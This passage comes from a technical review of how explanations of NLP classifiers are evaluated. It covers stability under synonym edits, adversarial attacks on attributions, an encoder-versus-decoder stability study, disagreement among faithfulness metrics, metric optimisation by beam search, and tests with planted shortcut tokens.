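Here $s_y$ is the probability of the original label and $\|x - \tilde{x}\|_0$ counts the replaced words. The stability score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, so higher is better. The experiments use $k = 4$, with $\tau = 0.1$ for BERT and $\tau = 0.2$ for the BiLSTM.

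Trying every combination of synonyms would take too long, so the search is greedy:

1. For each word, collect synonyms from its nearest neighbours in a space of word embeddings, after filtering out antonyms, which often lie close by.
2. Start with the highest-ranked word, try each of its synonyms, compute a new explanation each time, and keep the synonym that changes the ranking most.
3. Continue with the next word in the ranking until the search has replaced four words or the probability has changed by more than $\tau$.

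The search only needs the explainer's output, so it works for LIME and occlusion as well as for gradients, but it is slow for explainers that query the model many times. With ten synonyms for each of four words and 500 variants per LIME explanation, testing one text takes about 20,000 classifier runs. As with the search for the smallest flip, a greedy search can miss the worst case, so the true stability may be lower than the score.

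Two random rankings have a correlation of 0 on average, but the search keeps the pairs that disagree most, so a random explainer scores below 0. Random explanations of BERT on film-review sentences, for example, scored −0.34.

Some of the published edits are hardly synonyms. In one news text, "billion" became "trillion" and General Motors became "comprehensive motors". BERT's output did not change, but the correlation between the explanations fell to 0.317. In another, the price of a "barrel" of oil became the price of a "canon". Readers would notice these edits, and it is not obvious that a good explanation should stay the same after them. In two of the printed examples for BERT, the output also changed by 0.12 and 0.15, more than the stated limit of 0.1. The search stops only after the change in probability exceeds the limit, so it may keep the replacement that exceeded it.

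A correct explanation can be unstable even when the synonyms are good. Suppose the toy classifier also gives "splendid" a weight of 1.3 and "touching" a weight of 1.4. Replacing "superb moving" with "splendid touching" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.891 to 0.858, well within the limit. The top-ranked word changes from "superb" to "touching", which replaced the second-ranked word, "moving". Both explanations list the exact weights, so the ranking changes because the classifier uses the words differently. The limit on the probability makes such cases rarer but can't exclude them, because gains and losses from several words can cancel out.

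### Scoring the difference between two explanations

Every stability measure needs a number for how different two lists of attributions are, and the choice of number matters. The table below uses a ten-word text. Pearson correlation compares the attribution values, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Top-5 overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of five highest-ranked words, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

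| What changes after the edit | Spearman | Pearson | Top-5 overlap | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words keep attributions of 2 and 1; eight words below 0.01 reverse their order | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 | same |
| The words with 2 and 1 trade places; the rest stay | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1 | changes |
| Two words with 1.01 and 1.00 trade places; the rest are near 0 and stay | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | changes |

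In the first row, the highlighting would look the same to any reader, yet the rank correlation is about the same as for two unrelated rankings. Spearman's correlation gives the order of the least important words as much weight as the order of the most important. This is a serious drawback for long texts, where most words have attributions close to zero and their order depends on small amounts of noise.

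A measure based on the top word can instead exaggerate small changes. In the last row, two words contribute almost equally, so a change of 0.01 in each attribution is enough to count as a change of reason. This measure fairly describes what the user sees if the interface displays only one word, but the Pearson correlation is closer if the interface shades all ten words by their attributions. It would make sense to choose the measure that matches the display and also report one that uses the sizes of the attributions, so that near-ties are not mistaken for large changes.

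Computing a correlation also requires pairing the words of the two versions. This is simple when each synonym takes the position of the word it replaces. When the edit deletes words or translates the whole text, some words have no counterpart, and the software has to drop them or count them as changed.

### Attacks on explanations

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for edits that change an explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They call their method TextExplanationFooler. Write $A(s)$ for the attributions of a text $s$. Their robustness score is

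$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}} d\left(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\right), \qquad d = 1 - \frac{\text{PCC} + 1}{2}$$

where PCC is the Pearson correlation of the attributions. The distance $d$ is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.5 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Unlike Yin and colleagues, they place no limit on how far the probability may move, as long as the label stays the same.

The search masks each word in turn to rank the words by how much they affect the explanation. It then goes through them from most to least influential, tries up to 15 synonyms of the same part of speech for each, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. It skips stop words such as "the" and stops when it has replaced a set share of the text, which ranged up to 40% in the experiments.

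They tested the attack on news stories, short and long film reviews, Yelp reviews and fake-news articles. For each dataset they trained a convolutional network, two LSTMs, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients or attention weights. In every combination they tried, the attack lowered the correlations much further than random synonyms did. In one example, a review praised a horror film for "excitement and milla power". Changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" left the probability of "positive" at 0.99 but lowered the correlation of the attributions to below 0.2. No architecture was clearly more robust than the others under gradients or integrated gradients, but the attention weights of transformers held up better.

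Their comparison of weaker attacks shows that the choice of synonym matters more to the attack's success than the choice of which word to replace. Choosing the words at random but the synonyms carefully worked almost as well as the full attack, while choosing the words carefully but the synonyms at random worked only slightly better than a fully random attack.

An attacker does not need access to the model. Edits computed for one model and explainer also changed the explanations of others, though less strongly. Ivankay and colleagues also listed the replacements their attack made most often in each dataset, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "avowed" for "said". Applying these lists mechanically to new texts lowered the correlations without querying the target model.

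Some of these edits are conspicuous, and the robustness score does not take this into account. Two edits that change the explanation equally get the same score even if one of them makes nonsense of the sentence. The doctoral thesis *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text* gives this as the reason for a new definition, which Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, set out in detail. It returns to the Lipschitz idea and divides by the distance between the texts:

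$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \frac{d\left(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\right)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

The label must again stay the same. A lower average $k$ over a dataset means more stable explanations. The distance $d_s$ is measured with either a sentence encoder, which is a network that turns a sentence into a vector reflecting its meaning, or the relative rise in perplexity, where perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a language model. New grammatical errors are also counted, but reported separately.

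One of the paper's examples shows the effect of the division. The original text is "press the delete key", which the classifier labels negative. The older attack changes "press" to "newspaper", which fits the wrong meaning of the word. The correlation between the attributions falls to 0.6 and the similarity between the sentences to 0.8, so $k$ is about 0.2 divided by 0.2, and the paper reports 1.1. The new attack changes "press" to "hit". The correlation falls to −0.05 and the similarity only to 0.98, so $k$ is about 0.53 divided by 0.02, and the paper reports 30. The second edit is much stronger evidence of an unstable explanation, because almost anyone would accept the two sentences as equivalent.

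The new attack finds such words by hiding a word and using a masked language model to predict replacements from the context. For most combinations of model and explainer, its average $k$ was 30% to 50% higher than the older attack's with sentence encoders and 50% to 150% higher with perplexity. These figures are totals over the range of replacement shares. Tests with the older attack had therefore overestimated the stability of these explanations, and a better attack could lower the estimate again.

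Dividing by a very small distance makes $k$ depend heavily on the sentence encoder. If the encoder gave "hit the delete key" a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, $k$ would double. Replacement words can also fit the context but change the meaning. In a sports story, the attack changed "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 0.97, but "playoffs" and "steelers" are new evidence for the label "sports", so an accurate explanation should probably highlight them.

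### Typical edits and the stability of LIME

A worst-case search shows that a damaging edit exists, but not how often users will meet one. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much an explanation changes on average under small, ordinary variations. Its index is $1/(1+\Delta(x))$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the expected distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a random variation, so 1 means no change. The paper's benchmark covers images, brain signals, movement data and electricity demand, but no text. The index is easy to adapt to text, because an experimenter only has to choose a distribution of edits such as typos or synonyms.

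Any such test of LIME needs an extra control: measuring how much the explanation changes between two runs on the same unedited text. The runs can differ because LIME fits its regression to randomly chosen variants of the text. Without this control, an experimenter may attribute sampling noise to the edit. The noise is likely to be worse for long texts, because the same number of variants has to cover more words. In Yin and colleagues' test, which used at most 800 variants per explanation, LIME's stability for BERT was 0.46 on film-review sentences averaging 19 words but only 0.002 on Yelp reviews averaging 120 words.

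Zhang and colleagues compared LIME with occlusion as explainers for BERT, using 180 film-review sentences. After random edits, LIME's top word changed in 74.4% of cases and occlusion's in 58.9%. The top-5 overlaps were closer, at 0.513 for LIME and 0.549 for occlusion. Zhang and colleagues take the high rates for both explainers as a sign that BERT itself is unstable, but without a rerun of LIME on unedited text, we can't tell how much of its rate is due to sampling.

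### The Workday study

The comparison with LIME was a side check in a much larger experiment on random edits. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations become more stable when a company replaces an older classifier with a large language model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read the whole text at once and are usually fine-tuned to output a label. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which predict the next token. The researchers used occlusion as the explainer throughout.

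They used film-review sentences (SST-2), news items (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB), with 200 texts for each pair of model and dataset. There were six kinds of edit: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Each had three levels of severity, which for most edits meant changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. This gives 18 edits per text and 64,800 cases in total. The main measure was the top-word change rate:

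$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{top}_1(x_i) \neq \text{top}_1(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

| Model | Parameters | Top-word change rate | Same, unchanged labels only | Top-5 overlap | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 | 96.1% |
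| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 98.5% |

The encoders averaged 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, a reduction of 73%. The gap was widest on the full film reviews (0.60 against 0.16). The proportional reduction was largest on the news items, at 83%, where Llama 70B's top word changed in only 3.1% of cases. The top-5 overlap shows the same pattern, so near-ties for the top word don't fully explain the gap. An average overlap of 0.61 means that three or four of the top five words usually stayed the same.

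An explanation can be expected to change when the label does, so the fourth column leaves out cases with a new label. This lowers the decoders' rates slightly and the encoders' hardly at all. The remaining cases can still include large changes in probability. For example, a text whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is kept because its label is the same, whereas Yin and colleagues would exclude it.

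Nearly all of the gap between encoders and decoders comes from edits that damage the text. Deleting words changed the top word in 83.4% of cases for encoders and 19.8% for decoders, and shuffling words changed it in 69.2% and 22.1%. Synonyms and back-translation changed it in only about 3% of cases for encoders and 2% for decoders. If these figures are right, an ordinary synonym almost never changes the top word, even in BERT, so the everyday risk from paraphrasing seems fairly small. This is consistent with the attacks by Ivankay and colleagues, which choose synonyms for the damage they do.

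The study does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because even the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say a clean comparison would need smaller decoders or larger encoders. Among the decoders, the change rate was 44% lower for the model with 70 billion parameters than for those with 7 or 8 billion, so size could also account for much of the gap between encoders and decoders.

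A more basic doubt is whether the encoders, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, were fine-tuned for these tasks. The paper doesn't say, and it reports no accuracies. Before fine-tuning, the part of the model that outputs the label has random weights, so the model tends to give every text nearly the same probabilities. The label then hardly ever changes, while tiny, meaningless differences decide which word ranks first. This would produce the table's pattern of almost perfectly stable labels and very unstable top words.

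RoBERTa's label consistency was 1.000 on every dataset, so at most one label changed among 3,600 edited versions of the SST-2 sentences. Some of those versions had lost a fifth of their words. By comparison, Chrysostomou and Aletras flipped the label of 24% of film-review sentences by removing a single well-chosen word. Zhang and colleagues say that encoders met accuracy thresholds in Workday's own applications, and fine-tuned models may have produced these results. But a table of accuracies, like those in Yin and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues, would have shown whether they did.

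The decoders' low rates could also be partly artificial. When several words tie for the highest attribution, the software picks the leftmost. If a language model is so confident that removing any one word leaves its probability at 1 after rounding, all the words tie. The first word is then ranked top before and after most edits, and the explanation gets a perfect stability score even though it contains no information. The control for unchanged labels would not detect this, and the paper does not report the number of ties, which would reveal it.

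Deleting words can also remove the top word itself, so the highlighted word has to change however good the explainer is. If the software deletes words at random, the chance of this is about equal to the share of words deleted, or roughly one in ten across the three levels. That could account for up to half of the decoders' rate of 19.8%, but little of the encoders' 83.4%. Very short texts have the opposite problem. The number of edited words is rounded down, so a 5% edit leaves a 19-word sentence unchanged.

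It is also unclear how the software matched words between the two versions. The formula for $\text{top}_1$ returns a word's position, so if an edit deletes an earlier word, the same top word has a new position. Taken literally, the measure would then count a change after nearly every deletion in a long review. Since deletion is one of six kinds of edit, this alone would bring the average for IMDB to about 0.17, but Llama 70B scored 0.115. The software therefore probably matched words in some other way, unless Llama's top word was often the first one. The rate of 2% to 3% under back-translation is just as puzzling, since translating a review into German and back usually changes its wording and word order.

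A smaller concern is that the confidence intervals treat the 3,600 cases for each model and dataset as independent, although they come from only 200 texts. The real intervals must therefore be wider. The gap between encoders and decoders is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but some of the differences between individual decoders may not be.

These doubts matter because Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies subject to audits switch to decoders. They estimate that explaining a text with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters costs 64 times as much as with BERT, and 636 times as much with Llama 70B. Before switching, a company could run the same test on its own fine-tuned encoder, using only edits that leave the top word in place.

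### Comparing different texts with the same label

Some recent work uses "stability" for a looser comparison, between different texts rather than an original and its edited version. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an Explanation Stability Score as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP attributions of pairs of reviews with the same label. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

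On the SST-2 test sentences, BERT scored 0.110. After the experimenters replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, its score fell to 0.095, a statistically significant drop of 14% ($p = 0.021$). RoBERTa's score fell from 0.200 to 0.179, and that of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 0.006 to 0.005. Sakib and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of inconsistent reasoning.

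We should expect low scores even from a perfect explainer, because two reviews can be positive for different reasons. The toy classifier labels both "superb film" and "moving ending" as positive. The cosine between their explanations is 0 if we match attributions by word, because they have no words in common, but 1 if we match by position, because both texts have one important word followed by an irrelevant one. The paper does not specify which matching it uses, and neither number measures whether the explanations are stable.

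The drop after paraphrasing is also hard to interpret. It means the reviews' explanations became slightly less similar to each other, which could happen even if each review kept its own top word. The experimenters already had the attributions for every review before and after the synonyms were substituted, so they could have measured stability directly by taking the cosine between each review's attributions and those of its paraphrase.

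## Whether the measures agree, and what a good score shows

Palikhe and colleagues' 2025 survey lists comprehensiveness, both flip measures and the consistency of explanations under small edits as tests of faithfulness. Measures that test the same property should rank roughly the same explainers highest. Some of these measures do agree, but others nearly reverse each other's rankings, so an explainer can look like the best or the worst available depending on which measure its developers report. Sun adds that conclusions about faithfulness also vary across tasks and models, and in 2026 still calls validating such measures an open problem.

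### One word at a time or many

Zhou and Shah ran several measures on the same RoBERTa model and film-review sentences, so the measures can be compared directly. The last column of the table is the Spearman correlation between the attributions and the drop in probability from removing each word by itself.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Fraction to flip (lower is better) | Top-word flip test (higher is better) | Correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) |
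|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 36.1% | 23.0% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 39.6% | 16.9% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 40.6% | 26.4% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 54.5% | 10.5% | 0.162 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 72.3% | 3.4% | 0.004 |

Comprehensiveness and the fraction to flip rank the five explainers identically, although the first uses probabilities and the second only labels. Occlusion ranks fourth on both, but first on the top-word flip test, which uses only labels, and on the correlation in the last column, which uses probabilities. Whether a test uses probabilities or labels therefore matters less here than whether it removes one word or many.

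Occlusion scores best on the one-word tests because, like them, it removes one word at a time. It probably falls behind when more words are removed because it gives each of several redundant adjectives only a small attribution. LIME and SHAP also query the classifier on texts with many words missing, so their attributions can reflect the combined effect of such adjectives. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they explained BERT's predictions on Yelp reviews. Occlusion was best at finding a small set of influential words, but integrated gradients overtook it on comprehensiveness as the set grew.

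The top-word score also cannot exceed 26.4%, which is occlusion's score, because with two labels no ranking can beat occlusion on this test. In the other 73.6% of the sentences, no single removal flips the label. Removing LIME's top word flips it in 25.5% of the sentences, which is 97% of those where any single removal can. LIME is less than one percentage point behind occlusion, or about 16 sentences if the test set is the usual one of 1,821. On comprehensiveness, LIME leads occlusion by a much wider margin.

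The agreement between comprehensiveness and the fraction to flip comes from one model and one dataset, and integrated gradients and occlusion are nearly tied on both measures. On sufficiency, those two methods swap ranks (0.044 and 0.040), while LIME still ranks first and the gradient method last.

### Conflicts on a single text

Averages over a dataset can hide disagreements between measures on individual texts. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explainers on a small convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first on the fraction to flip and last on sufficiency, while occlusion ranked the other way round.

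Both results can be correct, because one measure removes the top-ranked words and the other keeps only them. A nine-word sentence also allows only nine values of the fraction, so a single word can decide which of two explainers ranks higher. LIME came first on both measures in Zhou and Shah's averages, which suggests that some of these conflicts cancel out over many texts, although the two studies used different models. That helps someone choosing an explainer for a whole system, but not an auditor examining one decision.

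To decide which measure to trust, Chan and colleagues tested the measures themselves. They define a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if measure $F$ scores $u$ as better:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which of two explainers is more faithful on a given text, so they pit explainers against random numbers instead:

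1. Pick a text at random, and one of six explainers: LIME, occlusion, or one of two versions each of the gradient method and integrated gradients.
2. Compute the explanation $u$.
3. Make a rival explanation $v$ by giving each word a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Record whether the measure scores $u$ as strictly better than $v$.

They repeated this 8,000 times for each dataset and model. The table shows averages over film-review sentences, full film reviews and news items. The last column gives the average number of classifier runs needed to score one explanation.

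| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word drops | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction to flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top-word flip test | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and need few runs. The top-word flip test has low diagnosticity mostly because it usually ends in a tie, with neither top word flipping the label. On film-review sentences, it correctly scored BERT's explainer above the random explanation in 14.8% of pairs. A coin toss would score 50% because it never ties. If random top words flip BERT's labels about as rarely as they flipped RoBERTa's (3.4%), the test scored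 the random explanation higher in at most 3.4% of pairs, and would be right in at least four of every five cases it decides. A larger sample of texts can partly make up for the ties.

On roughly one text in four, random numbers scored at least as well on comprehensiveness as a real explainer. Averaging over hundreds of texts can smooth out that much noise, but the comprehensiveness score of a single explanation is weak evidence on its own.

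The test also assumes that the explainer is better than the random numbers in almost every pair. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption is false for a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, but they have no way to measure $\varepsilon$. If one of the six explainers were no better than random, even a perfect measure would score only about 92%. People usually want a measure to tell a good explainer from a mediocre one, which is much harder than telling an explainer from random numbers.

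Two checks of closely related measures gave opposite results. The correlation as words are added tests whether the probability rises steadily as words return to an empty text, least important first. In the table it does nearly as well as comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah used a version based on ranks and found that random explanations got the best score (0.599, against 0.342 for LIME). They trace this to words that count against the label. In the toy review, the correct explanation adds "slow" first, so the probability of "positive" falls from 0.401 to 0.289 before it climbs, and the rank correlation is 0.58. An explanation that wrongly ranks "slow" second, just behind "superb", gets 0.88. The version that Chan and colleagues tested correlates the probabilities with the sizes of the attributions, which may be why this problem did not appear in their data. Either way, a measure can do well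 on diagnosticity and still score a correct explanation below a wrong one.

Later work also suggests that diagnosticity depends on the set-up. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which use the attributions themselves and not just a cut-off, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The scores varied more between tasks than between explainers, and the measures still ranked the explainers differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) keeps the definition of diagnosticity but replaces the random explanation used for comparison. Its method edits what a model has learned, which gives better grounds for saying which of two explanations is faithful. The paper applies this to explanations written in sentences, but the method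 would be worth trying on word-level attributions.

### Removal tests against stability

In these studies, measures that remove words disagree most sharply with measures of stability. Yin and colleagues applied both to BERT, along with their minimal flipping perturbation. The figures are averages over three training runs, with 200 texts per dataset. Their own explainer, VaPGD, tracks how far each embedding moves during a search for a change that flips the prediction.

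| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 (higher is better) | Minimal flipping perturbation, SST-2 (lower is better) | Stability, SST-2 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, Yelp | Stability, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.480 | 0.662 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.417 | 0.793 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.285 | 0.832 |
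| Gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.273 | 0.798 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | 0.166 | −0.254 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but its stability is poor on SST-2 and close to zero on Yelp. VaPGD has the best stability, but its comprehensiveness is well below LIME's. It also has the shortest flipping distance, as expected since it is built from the same kind of search, but it barely improves on the plain gradient.

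The study includes eight explainers besides the random one. On SST-2, the rank correlation over these eight is 0.87 between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and 0.81 between the flipping distance and stability. Agreement across the two pairs is slight, with comprehensiveness correlating at only 0.26 with the flipping distance and 0.21 with stability. Eight explainers are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large. Some of it arises because the plain gradient and VaPGD can rank words that oppose the label near the top, which worsens their comprehensiveness scores but not their flipping distance scores.

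The measures agree more on which explainers are worst than on which are best. On SST-2, gradient times input and DeepLIFT are the two lowest-ranked explainers on all four measures. A bad result on several unrelated measures is probably more informative than first place on one.

Yin and colleagues advise people to choose an explainer by the kind of faithfulness they need. Those who need two kinds could compromise. In the table, switching from LIME to occlusion on the Yelp reviews lowers comprehensiveness by 0.03 and raises stability by 0.66. This trade-off may not hold for other models, because the ranking of explainers changes even within the study. On a BiLSTM trained on the same reviews, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness (0.780) and LIME only 0.378.

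### Searching for the best possible score

The designers of the explainers in these tables built them on ideas such as slopes or game theory. Zhou and Shah ask why explainers shouldn't maximize the scores directly. Computing comprehensiveness requires only the text, the model's outputs and a ranking of the words. An explainer has access to all of these, so it can search for the ranking with the highest score. A classifier can't maximize its measured accuracy this way, because the correct label is hidden from it.

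For the two one-word tests, occlusion is already the best possible explainer, at least with two labels. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, trying every ranking is out of the question, because 19 words have about $10^{17}$ orders. But both scores are sums in which each term depends only on the words ranked so far, and that allows a beam search, which extends several promising partial rankings in parallel:

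1. Try each word in first place and compute the first term of comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.
2. Keep the best partial rankings, up to a fixed number called the beam size.
3. Extend each of them with every word not yet ranked, add the next term, and again keep only the best.
4. Stop when every word has a place, and return the ranking with the highest total.

In the toy review, putting "superb" first gives $0.366 - 0.059 = 0.307$ for the first term, putting "moving" first gives $0.141 - 0.245 = -0.104$, and the other words give lower values, so the search starts with "superb".

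With a beam size of 100, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. Even with a beam size of 1, which keeps one partial ranking, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 in 0.38 seconds. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these two measures as the definition of quality has no reason to use LIME.

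This would do no harm on a linear classifier. Removing the words with the largest signed contributions lowers the classifier's score most, and those same words support the label best when all others are removed. The ranking that does best on the measure is therefore the correct one, apart from ties. On a network where words interact, the ranking that does best may not be correct. LIME's first place among the older explainers then shows that its rankings come closest to the best possible result on the measure, but we need separate evidence that a better result means a more correct ranking.

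Conversely, any explainer can serve as a measure if we score other explanations by how close they come to its output. Zhou and Shah call this a duality between definitions and evaluations. The gradient method would score best on closeness to its own output, but that would not show that its explanations are good. Scoring best on comprehensiveness feels more meaningful because removing important words seems a natural test, but it has no special mathematical status.

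A ranking from the search contains less information than most explanations. Its values are evenly spaced, so the words in the toy review would get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, before a shift that makes as many signs as possible agree with occlusion. A reader could not tell that "superb" counts twice as much as "moving" or that "film" has no effect. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this but reply that popular measures rarely use the values and that many tools display only the top few words.

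### Does the search overfit?

The search may be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. The search might exploit the particular formula, so that its rankings score well on comprehensiveness but badly on closely related measures. It might also exploit the model's response to one unusual fragment of a sentence, ranking a word near the top because removing it from that fragment changes the output sharply, even though the word hardly matters elsewhere. LIME and SHAP average over many fragments, which reduces the effect of any one of them.

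Zhou and Shah first tried the search-based explanations on measures they had not been optimised for. The explanations had the best fraction to flip (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME) and came close to LIME and occlusion on the top-word flip test (25.0%). This is only mildly reassuring, because the fraction to flip is measured by removing the same words in the same order as for comprehensiveness. A harder test would have been stability under synonyms or the minimal flipping perturbation, where LIME's lead disappears in Yin and colleagues' results.

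They next added random noise to the ranks of the words. If the high scores depended on a few lucky combinations, shuffling the ranks slightly should make the scores drop sharply. The search-based scores fell a little faster than the others on two measures, but they were still the best when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, on sentences averaging 19 words. This is evidence against the idea that the search mostly finds lucky combinations.

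The third check uses human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. If the classifier relies on sentiment words, good attributions should correlate with these ratings. The search ranked second, behind LIME. As Zhou and Shah say, this check rests on an assumption about what the classifier uses, so it is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

They propose ultimately judging explanations by demonstrable utility, meaning whether people do a practical task better with them, such as finding a spurious correlation. Such a test would be useful, and it would be harder to optimise an explainer for it. But it would not establish faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting system would pass it.

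### Planting words whose role is known

A more direct approach is to train a classifier in such a way that the researchers know which words it must use. The explainer has no access to this knowledge, so it cannot optimise the score as it can with comprehensiveness. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a protocol for this. They take an ordinary dataset, copy some of its texts, insert invented tokens at random places and let these tokens determine the label. The altered copies enlarge the dataset by 20%. They used three kinds of planted rule:

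- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On texts that all contain it, the trained classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so no other words could have revealed the label. For the two-token rules, the researchers also added single planted tokens to ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the presence of an odd token would not itself be a clue.

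The score is precision, the share of the k top-ranked words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of planted tokens. The table shows results on film-review sentences. The LIME results use 3,000 variants of each text, with an "unknown word" symbol in place of removed words. The integrated gradients results use the raw score, with the mask symbol as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

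| Explainer | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

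The plain gradient, which does poorly on comprehensiveness, was almost perfect on BERT. On the LSTM, it found only about one of the two tokens whenever the rule required both. On comments labelled for toxicity, a reader would have had to go through the top 26 words of its LSTM ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the in-context rule. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of the shortcut connections between its layers, but they did not test this.

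Small changes to the settings affected the results a great deal. Averaging the gradient's components, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced the gradient method's precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on BERT with the single-token rule, a baseline of zeros gave 0.29 and the mask symbol gave 0.71. A padding symbol gave 0.79 with that rule but 0.14 with the ordered pair. A claim that "integrated gradients works" or "the gradient fails" is therefore of very little use without the settings.

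These results partly support comprehensiveness. In Yin and colleagues' tables, gradient times input scored close to random for BERT (0.257, with random at 0.202) but did well for the BiLSTM (0.520, with random at 0.162), and the tests with planted tokens show the same contrast. For the plain gradient on BERT, the two kinds of evidence conflict. One possible reason is that the classifier must be sensitive to a planted token, because swapping it for its partner would reverse the label. The gradient is good at finding such words, whereas comprehensiveness depends on how the classifier's output changes when a word is removed.

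Zhou and Shah planted ordinary words rather than invented tokens. They first gave every text a random label, so that its original words no longer predicted the label, and then added clues of different lengths. Some texts got a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent", and others a whole sentence such as "I like this movie." In a third variant, they replaced small words throughout the text according to the label. The words "in", "on" and "at" all became "in" for one label and "on" for the other, and punctuation marks became full stops or commas. These replacements affected 27% of the words on average. In some experiments they marked only one of the two labels, so that the absence of a clue indicated the other. The table gives the precision of each explainer.

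| Explainer | Word, both labels | Word, one label | Sentence, both labels | Sentence, one label | Replacements, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
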